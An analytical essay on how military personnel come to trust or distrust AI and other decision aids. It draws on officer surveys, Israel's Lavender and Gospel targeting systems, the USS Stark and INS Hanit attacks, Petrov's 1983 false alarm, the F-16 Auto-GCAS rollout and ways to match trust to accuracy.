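People's stated trust in AI may differ from how they act on its advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each officer read nine scenarios from a hypothetical war, which varied at random in features such as the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

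| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Lushenko interprets the results as scepticism, and the officers did trust some systems more than others, but nearly all the average ratings are above neutral. The one clear exception may reflect objections to how the system was used rather than doubt about whether it works, since a system could hit exactly what its operators intended and still kill many civilians.

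One officer commented, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. Lushenko has reported elsewhere that officers can support adopting AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. Lushenko also notes that policymakers and senior commanders can direct officers to adopt such systems, so officers may not have much choice.

A second survey, of nearly 500 students training at American universities to become officers, found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. Lushenko reports that the students were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, though the surveys measured different things. Neither of Lushenko's samples represents the US military as a whole.

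### Gospel, Lavender and the speed of approval in Gaza

Israel has used the AI systems Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends places to target, such as buildings and rocket launchers. Lavender estimates, as a percentage, how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. During the first weeks of the war, Lavender helped produce a list of 37,000 potential targets, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute.

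Critics say people barely checked the AI's results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites investigative reports of checks that lasted less than a minute, and other accounts mention 20 seconds for Lavender. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature is poor evidence of who is being killed when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds. The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

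The military and its defenders describe a more careful process. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, published in September 2026 after a critical film about the strikes, reports that trained air force officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions. NZ Herald describes an intelligence analyst vetting Gospel's recommendations before a senior officer adds them to a bank of targets. According to All Israel News, the military has also said that its AI tools reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. The military has an obvious interest in making that claim, and critics of the war have an interest in saying that nobody checked the AI's recommendations.

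Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, or at least misleading. Citing an investigation by The Washington Post, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British officer with Israeli contacts as saying that about 80 per cent confidence might be enough to confirm a target, while a low-value target might need 95 per cent and a high-value one as little as 60. The officer's account is second-hand, and official rules may differ.

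Such thresholds could also explain the short checks. If a commander has decided that any score above 80 per cent is good enough, an analyst needs only a few seconds to see whether a name qualifies. The analyst is following a rule and may have no opinion about how good the software is. The commander may not trust it too much either. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, four in ten people with a score of exactly 60 per cent would not be militants, and a commander who sets the threshold there has accepted that risk. The problem, if there is one, is how many mistaken killings the commander tolerates, and teaching analysts about automation bias would not change that.

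### How people come to rely on a machine they do not trust

RUSI says the hurried checks probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. Of these, only automation bias involves trusting the machine too much.

The pressure seems to have been considerable. According to a newspaper account cited by Ben Daniel, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Careful checking on this scale takes a lot of labour. If 50 analysts spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's 37,000 names, they would finish in about four hours. If they spent half an hour on each, they would need 37 ten-hour days. (This is only an illustration, because there is no public record of how many names they reviewed or how many people did the work.)

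A quota can produce bad approvals even from an analyst whose trust in an aid is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the analyst correctly believes that the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and has to process 60 targets in a ten-hour shift. A proper check takes half an hour, so the analyst can check only 20. If superiors count approvals and complain about delays, the analyst will probably approve the other 40 unchecked, knowing that about eight of them are wrong. More scepticism would not help unless the analyst also had more time or permission to leave targets unapproved.

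Orders can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures rather than the operators' psychology. Some commanders may see checking mainly as an obstacle. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes an investigation which found that the head of Israel's Unit 8200 had written a book under a pen name about removing the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An organisation that sees its analysts this way is unlikely to reward them for taking longer to check the AI's advice.

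Different conditions might explain why the Israeli experiment and the reports from Gaza disagree. Participants in an experiment can reject a strike without annoying a superior or falling behind, and know that researchers are watching. The same people might approve the same strike in seconds during a war. It is also possible that the reports describe only a few units, or that personnel who distrusted the aid in the experiment came to trust it through daily use. To find out, researchers would need to vary the time limit and the quota while keeping the aid's accuracy the same, which none of these experiments did.

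Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about trust. The law of war permits armed forces to attack enemy fighters but does not require them to attack every lawful target, and in the past most forces could not find them all. An aid that finds many more could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful and every officer trusts the aid as much as it deserves. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies that hate each other would have destroyed as much without the software.

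None of these studies measured how military personnel respond after a real aid fails. The cadets received feedback only during practice, and the Australian trainees worked with imitation labels, which they knew could be wrong. Lushenko surveyed each officer once about systems that did not exist, and says he did not study how trust changes over time.

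## What distrust costs and when it is justified

Trusting a decision aid too much or too little leads to mistakes, and simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how many. In the invented aircraft example, distrusting the aid adds many mistakes on average, but doubting one particular kind of output is nearly always right.

### The price of overriding a good aid

The operator in the aircraft example is right 85 per cent of the time and the aid 95 per cent. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 185 of every 1,000 aircraft, and the aid is right about 142 of those. An operator who always overrides the aid when they disagree makes 150 errors, compared with 50 if he or she always follows it, which is about half an extra error per override.

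Most operators override the aid only when something looks wrong, which helps if they choose the right cases. In the disagreements, the aid is wrong about 42 times. An operator who corrects half of those mistakes removes 21 errors, but also rejecting 15 per cent of the 142 correct outputs adds about as many. To reduce errors overall, the operator has to reject wrong outputs at more than 3.4 times the rate of correct ones.

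The operator's and the aid's errors are not independent if both use the same data. If both rely on the same old timetable, for example, they will often make the same mistake. Suppose this raises the number of aircraft they both get wrong to 30, from the seven or eight expected if their errors were independent. They then agree about 860 aircraft and are wrong about 3.5 per cent of those, up from less than 1 per cent. The operator will probably take the agreement as confirmation, although it is weaker evidence than it seems.

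Overriding the aid can be the right choice when the enemy uses deception. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 aircraft send a stolen friendly code that always fools the aid, while the operator watches them on camera and is still right 85 per cent of the time. The aid is now right in only 65 per cent of all disagreements, and in none of those about the 40 aircraft. An operator who suspects the trick should doubt the aid's labels that depend on the code and keep following the others. If the operator also relies on the code, both will be fooled, and the operator will see no disagreement that could reveal the error.

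### When most alerts are false

The aid is right in 77 per cent of disagreements overall, but when attackers are rare, its two labels differ greatly in how often they are right. As with the false alarms described earlier, only about 2 per cent of the aid's "hostile" alerts are true if one contact in 1,000 is hostile. The table adds the operator's own judgment of 100,000 such contacts, assuming that the operator and the aid are each as accurate on hostile contacts as on harmless ones.

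| Aid's label | Operator's own judgment | Contacts | Of which hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 830 | 81 |
| Hostile | Not hostile | 4,260 | 14 |
| Not hostile | Hostile | 14,240 | 4 |
| Not hostile | Not hostile | 80,670 | 1 |

An operator who thinks a flagged contact is harmless is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Even when the operator agrees with an alert, the contact is hostile only about one time in ten. But an operator who thinks an unflagged contact is hostile is almost always wrong. So it makes sense to doubt this aid's alerts, but not to distrust the aid in general.

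Doubting an alert is different from ignoring it. The alert raises the chance that a contact is hostile from 0.1 to about 2 per cent, which is a good reason to look again. An aid that labelled every contact "not hostile" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

### The threshold for acting

Counting errors treats a missed attack and a wrongful attack as equally bad, but they harm different people and can differ greatly in scale. Let *M* be the harm from failing to act against a real attacker, *W* the harm from acting against a harmless contact, and *p* the chance that the contact is hostile. Acting does less harm on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which gives this threshold:

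*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

| Harm of a missed attack compared with a needless action | Act if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 91 per cent |
| Equally bad | 50 per cent |
| 10 times as bad | 9 per cent |
| 53 times as bad | about 2 per cent |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1 per cent |

Firing on one of the aid's alerts without further evidence would therefore make sense only if missing a real attack were at least 53 times as bad as firing on a harmless aircraft. The same alert can easily justify a radio warning, which needs far less evidence because warning a harmless aircraft does almost no harm.

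The formula assumes that acting would stop the attack. It also doesn't replace the law, since a commander who values the ship very highly still needs a reasonable belief that the target is lawful.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes an extreme version of this trade-off. Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch but never launch by accident, and the political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information reduces both.

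### How disuse does harm

The most obvious harm of ignoring a good aid is a missed attack. Ignoring one can also lead to a wrongful strike, as at Kunduz, where the crew disregarded correct coordinates and attacked a hospital.

Checking labels by hand also takes time. If each label takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 takes 33 hours, while checking only the 185 disagreements takes about six. The extra work delays decisions and keeps operators from other tasks. A delay may do little harm when the target is a building, but it can be fatal when a missile is approaching.

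Blaming the wrong cause can prolong the harm. Suppose 20 of the aid's 50 errors come from an old timetable, but the crew blames the software and switches the aid off. Without the aid, the crew makes 150 errors. Updating the timetable would have cut the errors to 30. The old timetable also stays in the database, where it can mislead the next crew.

Real attacks that succeeded because people distrusted a good defence are harder to find. The missile strikes on USS Stark in 1987 and INS Hanit in 2006 may be examples, since both ships had working defences that were not in use.

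### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran and was almost an American ally. The ship had a Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, and launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form, found that the Phalanx stayed in standby throughout the attack. A sailor armed the chaff launchers seconds before the first missile hit.

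A silenced alarm is the clearest sign of distrust. An analysis by the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the operator of a system for detecting radar signals had turned off its audible missile warning because it went off too easily and distracted him. False alarms had apparently led him to stop using the warning, much as they do in laboratory studies. It is unclear whether turning it off mattered, because neither of the system's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and the system's software may have been out of date.

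The captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That is a sensible reason not to leave it in automatic all the time, but it doesn't explain why nobody made it ready as the fighter came closer. The Phalanx had also intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew of the problem, but one of his officers had told him the gun would work in another mode.

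The orders do little to explain the crew's restraint. The rules of engagement called for graduated action and added, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had responded to an approaching Iraqi fighter by turning broadside, loading a missile and arming its chaff. However, the Naval Institute's analysis suggests that briefings encouraged restraint, since shooting down a friendly aircraft would have been a political disaster.

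The main cause was probably the crew's assessment of the threat. Sharp found that the officer running the combat information centre gave "little or no credence" to the idea that the Iraqi pilot would attack. When an operator asked to warn the fighter when it was 43 nautical miles away, the officer replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the centre noticed.

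The officer had some grounds for this belief, since Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. The low chance of an attack was a good reason not to shoot. But even if that chance was only one in 330, arming the chaff was worthwhile as long as being hit unprepared was more than about 330 times as bad as arming it for nothing, which it surely was.

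Brindel later blamed the ship's equipment, writing in a letter covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* that its radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Sharp blamed Brindel's leadership and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. A congressional report quoted by Time concluded more cautiously that better actions would have made a hit less likely but not impossible. The missiles also came from near the edge of the area the Phalanx could cover.

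Each man may have been partly right, and where the fault lay matters for more than their reputations. If the electronics were at fault, replacing the officers would have left similar ships just as vulnerable, whereas better electronics would have helped much less if the crew was unprepared.

### INS Hanit, 2006

On 14 July 2006, a missile fired by Hezbollah from the Lebanese coast killed four sailors on the Israeli warship Hanit. The ship's Barak system, which could intercept such missiles, was off. The official explanation changed over the following months.

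Greenberg reports in *Inquiry* that the day after the attack, the navy said it had not activated the system because many Israeli aircraft were in the area. *Navy probe blames faulty intelligence for missile ship hit* (Globes, 2006) reports that by 20 July, investigators had concluded that the missile ships' systems were on standby because nobody had identified an anti-ship missile threat. In November, a panel under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched Barak off about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post.

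None of these explanations suggests that the officer thought Barak was unreliable. Greenberg reports in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that the navy chief, David Ben Bashat, attributed the officer's decision to the navy's assessment that there was no missile threat. That morning, another officer had raised the possibility that Hezbollah had such missiles, and senior officers had called it "imaginary and groundless". Military intelligence said it had informed the navy of this possibility in 2003.

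It was reasonable to worry that Barak might fire on Israeli aircraft in automatic mode, but that worry could justify leaving it off only if the navy was almost certain that there were no missiles. Suppose automatic mode had one chance in 10,000 each night of killing two Israeli airmen, but would stop a missile that would otherwise kill four sailors. Leaving it on would save lives on average if the nightly chance of such a missile was above one in 20,000.

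Faulty equipment was not a good excuse either. One of the ship's main radars had a fault that the crew had not reported to the captain, but Opall-Rome reports in *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* that it reduced only the radar's range. The ship was close enough to shore that the radar could have detected the missile if the crew had operated it properly.

Ben Bashat argued that working defences would have made no difference, because two other ships detected the missile and mistook it for Israeli aircraft. A crew might have refused to fire at it for that reason, but this doesn't show that Barak would have failed in automatic mode. In *Committee*, Kessner (2006) cites industry and defence sources who thought that any of the ship's four layers of defence could have stopped the missile. Some of these sources had an interest in protecting their products' reputations,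 though the official inquiry also found no technical errors in Barak.

Katz, in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers*, reports that the electronics officer who touched the switch lost his post and could no longer serve on ships. The captain, the fleet's commander and the head of naval intelligence received reprimands. This seems fairer than blaming the electronics officer alone, since he acted on a belief his superiors shared.

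The attacks on the Stark and the Hanit are weak evidence that distrust of machines leaves ships defenceless, because people's main mistake in both cases was misjudging the enemy. Where they did doubt the equipment, they mainly worried that it might fire at the wrong aircraft, and the Patriot shootdowns show that this can happen.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that used satellites to watch for American nuclear missiles. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues write that it gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the warning was false.

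Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. According to Physics Today, he later explained that a real American attack would probably have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the satellite system had only just entered service. Petrov also knew it had flaws. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed no missiles, but it could detect them only well after launch, so this was weak evidence at first.

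Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he said in an interview in *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The threshold formula shows why it could be right to doubt the warning even at those odds. If reporting a false attack was ten times as bad as failing to report a real one, he should have confirmed the warning only if he was more than 91 per cent sure. Soviet leaders who feared losing their own missiles on the ground might have set the threshold lower, because waiting for radar would have delayed them by minutes.

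The five reported missiles also weren't independent pieces of evidence. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The system's "highest" confidence rating could not account for a fault in its own filter. The designers had tried to prevent this kind of error by pointing the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space.

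Petrov had little to gain from his doubt. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes dismissing the alarm as a breach of his instructions, and Petrov said nobody would have objected if he had passed on the warning. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

Petrov's doubt is a good model because he based it on what he knew about the warning system and that particular alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night for a much worse reason, so Petrov's success doesn't show that people should generally distrust warnings. He is famous because he turned out to be right, and the same choice would have looked like negligence if the missiles had been real.

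### Is wrongful trust the greater danger?

One argument for erring on the side of distrust is that a machine can repeat its mistake wherever people use it. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications because of a software fault as they crossed the international date line. Eight navigators working by hand would have been very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Horowitz and colleagues also warn of "tight coupling", in which one action triggers the next before a person can intervene.

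Suppose 100 crews with the same aid each meet the same new type of airliner. The aid has a 5 per cent chance of mislabelling this type, and if it does, it will mislabel it for every crew. Without the aid, each crew has an independent 15 per cent chance of getting it wrong.

Following the aid leads to an average of five errors, compared with 15 when crews ignore it, but it brings a one-in-20 chance that all 100 crews err together. If 100 errors are 100 times as bad as one, the aid is still the better choice. It may not be if simultaneous errors make each other worse, for example by starting a war. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, following the aid is about twice as bad as ignoring it.

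Reliance can also weaken the people who are supposed to catch the aid's mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues note that operators may lose the skill to take over, so the 85 per cent accuracy in the example might not last if they always follow the aid.

People can repeat one error at scale without trusting a machine too much. Globes describes several Israeli missile ships in standby because of a single mistaken assessment. An order to switch off an aid after a notorious failure could likewise disable good equipment across a fleet. An advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it everywhere, provided that people have blamed the right cause.

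The argument from scale is therefore strongest for aids that many units share and that lead quickly to irreversible attacks, such as software that proposes hundreds of targets a day. It is much weaker for a ship's missile defence. The Hanit's operators had about 20 seconds to recognise the attack, and distrusting their equipment more would not have helped them.

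## How trust can be matched to accuracy after an error

After an aid makes a mistake, its users need to know how often it is wrong and whether anyone has fixed the fault. They can rarely work this out from their own experience, because a crew may see only one failure a month and misjudge its cause. Most remedies therefore try to give users better evidence about the aid.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

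The simplest remedy is to tell people how accurate the aid is. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian experiments that tested this with a simulated infantry device. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. Enemies, civilians and friends with broken transponders do not answer, so the lack of a reply means only "unknown".

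As on the Gettysburg, how much weight silence deserves depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose a patrol meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, and one friend in four has a dead transponder. The device then gets no answer from 125 people, of whom 80 per cent are enemies. If half the friends' transponders are dead, the figure drops to 67 per cent. Suppose also that shooting a friend is three times as bad as letting an enemy go. The threshold formula then gives 75 per cent, so silence alone would be enough to act on in the first case but not in the second. (Real rules of engagement demand more.)

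Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who published the main experiment in 2009, measured reliance in a similar way. They calculated how readily a person should shoot given the device's accuracy, then compared this with how readily participants did shoot. Participants used the device more if they trusted it and trusted it more if they thought it accurate, but they often misjudged its accuracy. Bryant reports that their trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure.

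In a 2011 paper, Neyedli and colleagues tested ways of displaying an identification device's reliability. In one, a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and people using it became better at telling friends from enemies. People also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its answer than when it showed them separately. A combined display that put altitude on the large screens would plausibly have helped on the Vincennes too.

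Reliability figures can become wrong when conditions change. If the same patrol met nine friends for every enemy, with one transponder in four dead, only 31 per cent of the people who gave no answer would be enemies. A soldier who still believed the 80 per cent figure would trust the device far too much.

Knowing about a fault doesn't always help people work around it. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) studied a map that displays the positions of friendly forces. A ten-second delay made the map much less useful whether or not people knew about it. A soldier running at three metres a second covers 30 metres in that time, and people warned that the position is old still don't know the new one.

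Disclosure can also raise trust without improving decisions. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with an aid that drew a box around suspected ones. The aid was right in 83 per cent of trials throughout, but the kind of error varied. In one block of 100 images it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in another 12 false alarms and missed 5. People who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, and the change between blocks affected their answers less, but they were no better at finding mines. After some practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time without the aid and 81 or 82 per cent with it, so they had little to gain from trusting it more.

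That experiment also shows how easy it is to misstate reliability. For the second kind of block, the researchers told participants to expect a false alarm in 24 per cent of trials, but that was the rate among images without a mine. The rate across all trials was 12 per cent. An operator deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know what share of the aid's alerts were false, which was 21 per cent.

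### Confidence scores and explanations

Users can judge which outputs to doubt from a confidence score for each output, which a single accuracy figure doesn't allow, provided that the scores are lower when the aid is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the invented warship's aid, which is right 95 per cent of the time, marks 900 of 1,000 labels "high confidence" and 100 "low confidence". If 9 of the first group and 41 of the second are wrong, an operator who follows the aid on the first group and trusts their own judgment on the second makes about 24 errors, compared with 50 if they always follow the aid. This assumes that the operator is still right 85 per cent of the time on the difficult cases, which is generous. But if the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the low-confidence group contains only five of the aid's errors, and the same strategy produces 60 errors, 10 more than always following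 the aid.

Confidence scores can be meaningless or misleading. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high and right when it is low. An armed force would have to check the scores against known answers before displaying them, and again when it moved the aid to a new region.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Having the AI ask users questions about the decision also helped. Displaying its past performance probably made people rely on it more even when it was wrong. This seems to conflict with the Canadian results, but a good record only supports relying on an aid in general and can't be used to identify which outputs are wrong.

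Explanations do not always help people match their trust to an AI's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make their answers more accurate. A commander who felt surer after reading an explanation might see less reason to order another check, even though the decision was no better.

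*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether explanations work better when only people who distrust the AI see them. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent and improved accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. Showing them all the time did not bring similar benefits and made people less accurate in a diagnosis task. In some versions, users whose trust was not low apparently relied on the explanations too much and accepted wrong output.

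These results make sense if explanations mainly make people more likely to accept the aid's output. This helps people who are about to reject good advice but harms those about to accept bad advice, and the source data in the Israeli targeting experiment could have had either effect. A more promising kind of explanation identifies where the aid might fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations improved decisions more than general accounts of the AI's reasoning did. On the warship, this might be a note beside the label that the airline timetable is four months old.

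### Apologies, explanations and real repairs

Researchers have tried apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to restore trust after a robot fails. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective methods, and specific explanations work better than vague ones. But *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that Esterwood and Robert found no strategy that fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures.

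People seem to judge a machine's manners separately from its competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its abilities. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct the problem. Wanting to see a correction is sensible with military equipment, because an apology doesn't show that the next output will be right.

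Most of this research counts regained trust as success, whether or not the machine deserves it. *When Robots Say No* describes a study in which the explanation that best repaired trust attributed the failure to external factors. A supplier that wanted to keep its customers would therefore have a reason to blame bad data or the user even if its software was at fault.

A better aim is to make people's trust reflect the repair. Suppose an operator remembers 190 successes and 10 failures, for a trust of 0.95, and an old timetable caused four of the failures. Once someone has updated the timetable and a test has confirmed the fix, the operator should stop counting those four. That leaves 190 successes out of 196, or about 0.97. If the update didn't work, or the timetable was never the cause, trust should stay where it was. To make this correction, the operator needs to know what caused each failure.

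### Training with realistic failures

Training can let people see an aid fail before an error kills someone, but ordinary practice may include too few failures. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a trainee who sees 20 outputs has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors. Instructors can add failures, but a trainee who sees five in 20 may conclude that the aid is right only 75 per cent of the time. Instructors probably need to tell trainees the aid's real accuracy and focus the exercises on the conditions in which errors happen, such as a degraded transponder link.

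Crews also need practice resisting their own expectations. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When a briefing warned them of a general threat, they were more likely to report enemies. They did not become significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2009) proposes training to counter such expectations, but it is a research agenda and does not test whether the training works.

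Experience may also stop distrust of one component from spreading to others. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same group. It is unclear whether ordinary operators could learn to do this in a short course.

### The F-16 collision-avoidance system

The best field evidence on gaining users' trust concerns Auto-GCAS, a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. It acts without asking, so it isn't a decision aid, but it helps only if pilots accept it, because they can switch it off. They had strong reasons to want it, since flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Even so, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce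 resistance" from pilots.

The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot's mission second and preventing a collision third. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how engineers worked out when an activation would annoy a pilot. Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached their own limit and rated their anxiety. This gave the engineers the latest moment at which pilots would act themselves. The time between that moment and the last possible moment to clear the ground became the "nuisance budget", the period in which the system could take over without seeming premature.

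In interviews, 15 test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked two arrows on the display that move together as the system gets closer to activating, and a pull-up similar to what they would have done themselves. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows might encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground.

Researchers then followed operational F-16 pilots for three years. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three. The activation rate in the table seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

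| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Activation rate | About 10 per cent | About 20 per cent | About 34 per cent |

The system made many errors early on, and some units flew with it off. Lyons notes that how pilots explained these errors mattered, as did whether they had technical information about them. In the second year, a video of the system saving a student pilot changed many minds. By the third year, the system was part of the pilots' curriculum, and engineers were preparing a fix for a remaining nuisance problem.

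Nobody can say how much each of these things contributed to the rise in trust, since they happened together and there was no comparison group. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and those who disliked the system may have been less likely to take part. Lyons works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. But the rise in trust was probably justified. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

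Rescue stories would build trust less easily in a targeting aid than in a system that keeps pilots from hitting the ground. A rescued pilot can describe what happened, and everyone can see how close the ground was. When a targeting aid correctly labels an airliner and nobody fires, there is usually no visible event to record. Rescue stories are also one-sided because they leave out the times the aid was wrong. An armed force could document less dramatic successes by checking a random sample of the aid's outputs each month and sharing the results with crews.

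### Working out what failed

None of these remedies works well if people have blamed the wrong part of the system. To find the part at fault, investigators need a record of what the software received, which version was running and exactly what appeared on the operator's screen. The Aegis tapes let investigators do this for the Vincennes. With modern software, they can also rerun the same version with the faulty data corrected.

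| What investigators find | Where the error probably lies |
|---|---|
| The output becomes right when they correct an old record | Data |
| The output stays wrong with correct inputs | Processing |
| The output was right, but many other crews misread a replay of the screen | Display |
| The output was right, and other crews read it correctly | Reading or decision |

The replay needs few people. With 20 trained operators, the chance that all of them read the display correctly is about 1 per cent if it misleads one operator in five, and 98 per cent if it misleads one in a thousand. To avoid hindsight, the investigators should not tell them how the incident ended. Reading the display in a quiet room is easier than it was during the incident, so even if everyone reads it correctly, it may be too hard to read in battle.

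Language models complicate the test because they can give different answers to the same input, so investigators would have to run each version of the input many times. If a model classified a building as military in 90 of 100 runs with the old record and in 5 of 100 with a corrected one, the old record would be the main cause of the error, though the model's remaining error rate would still be worrying.

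The test can also reveal more than one cause. At Minab, the school might have stayed off the list if its record had been current, or if a commander had heeded the warnings about old data. Running Maven again with a corrected entry would at least show whether the software would still have proposed the site.

### Keeping safety inquiries apart from discipline

People who fear punishment have a reason to call the screen confusing or to say nothing. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force therefore usually holds two inquiries. A safety board looks for causes and can promise witnesses confidentiality. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence and normally publishes a report, which commanders can use when considering discipline.

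Critics can object that this protects people who should answer for what they did. An officer might admit to the safety board that he ignored a warning, then decline to repeat it to anyone who could punish him. The objection is stronger for a strike on civilians than for a crash, because the victims' families have no part in the arrangement and may never see the safety report.

The usual reply is that the promise of confidentiality covers only what witnesses say under it. Logs, recordings and the software remain available to both inquiries, so a disciplinary inquiry can still establish that a warning was on the screen when an officer approved the target. Without the promise, the officer might have lied, leaving the next crew with the same fault. It seems plausible that confidentiality makes witnesses more honest, though this is hard to test.

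The reply is convincing only if the second inquiry takes place and people outside the armed forces can read its findings. A confidential safety inquiry on its own would give the families at Minab no more than they have now. Good records also make the arrangement less important, because investigators who can replay what the screen showed depend less on people to describe it honestly.

### Rules on decision aids, training and incidents

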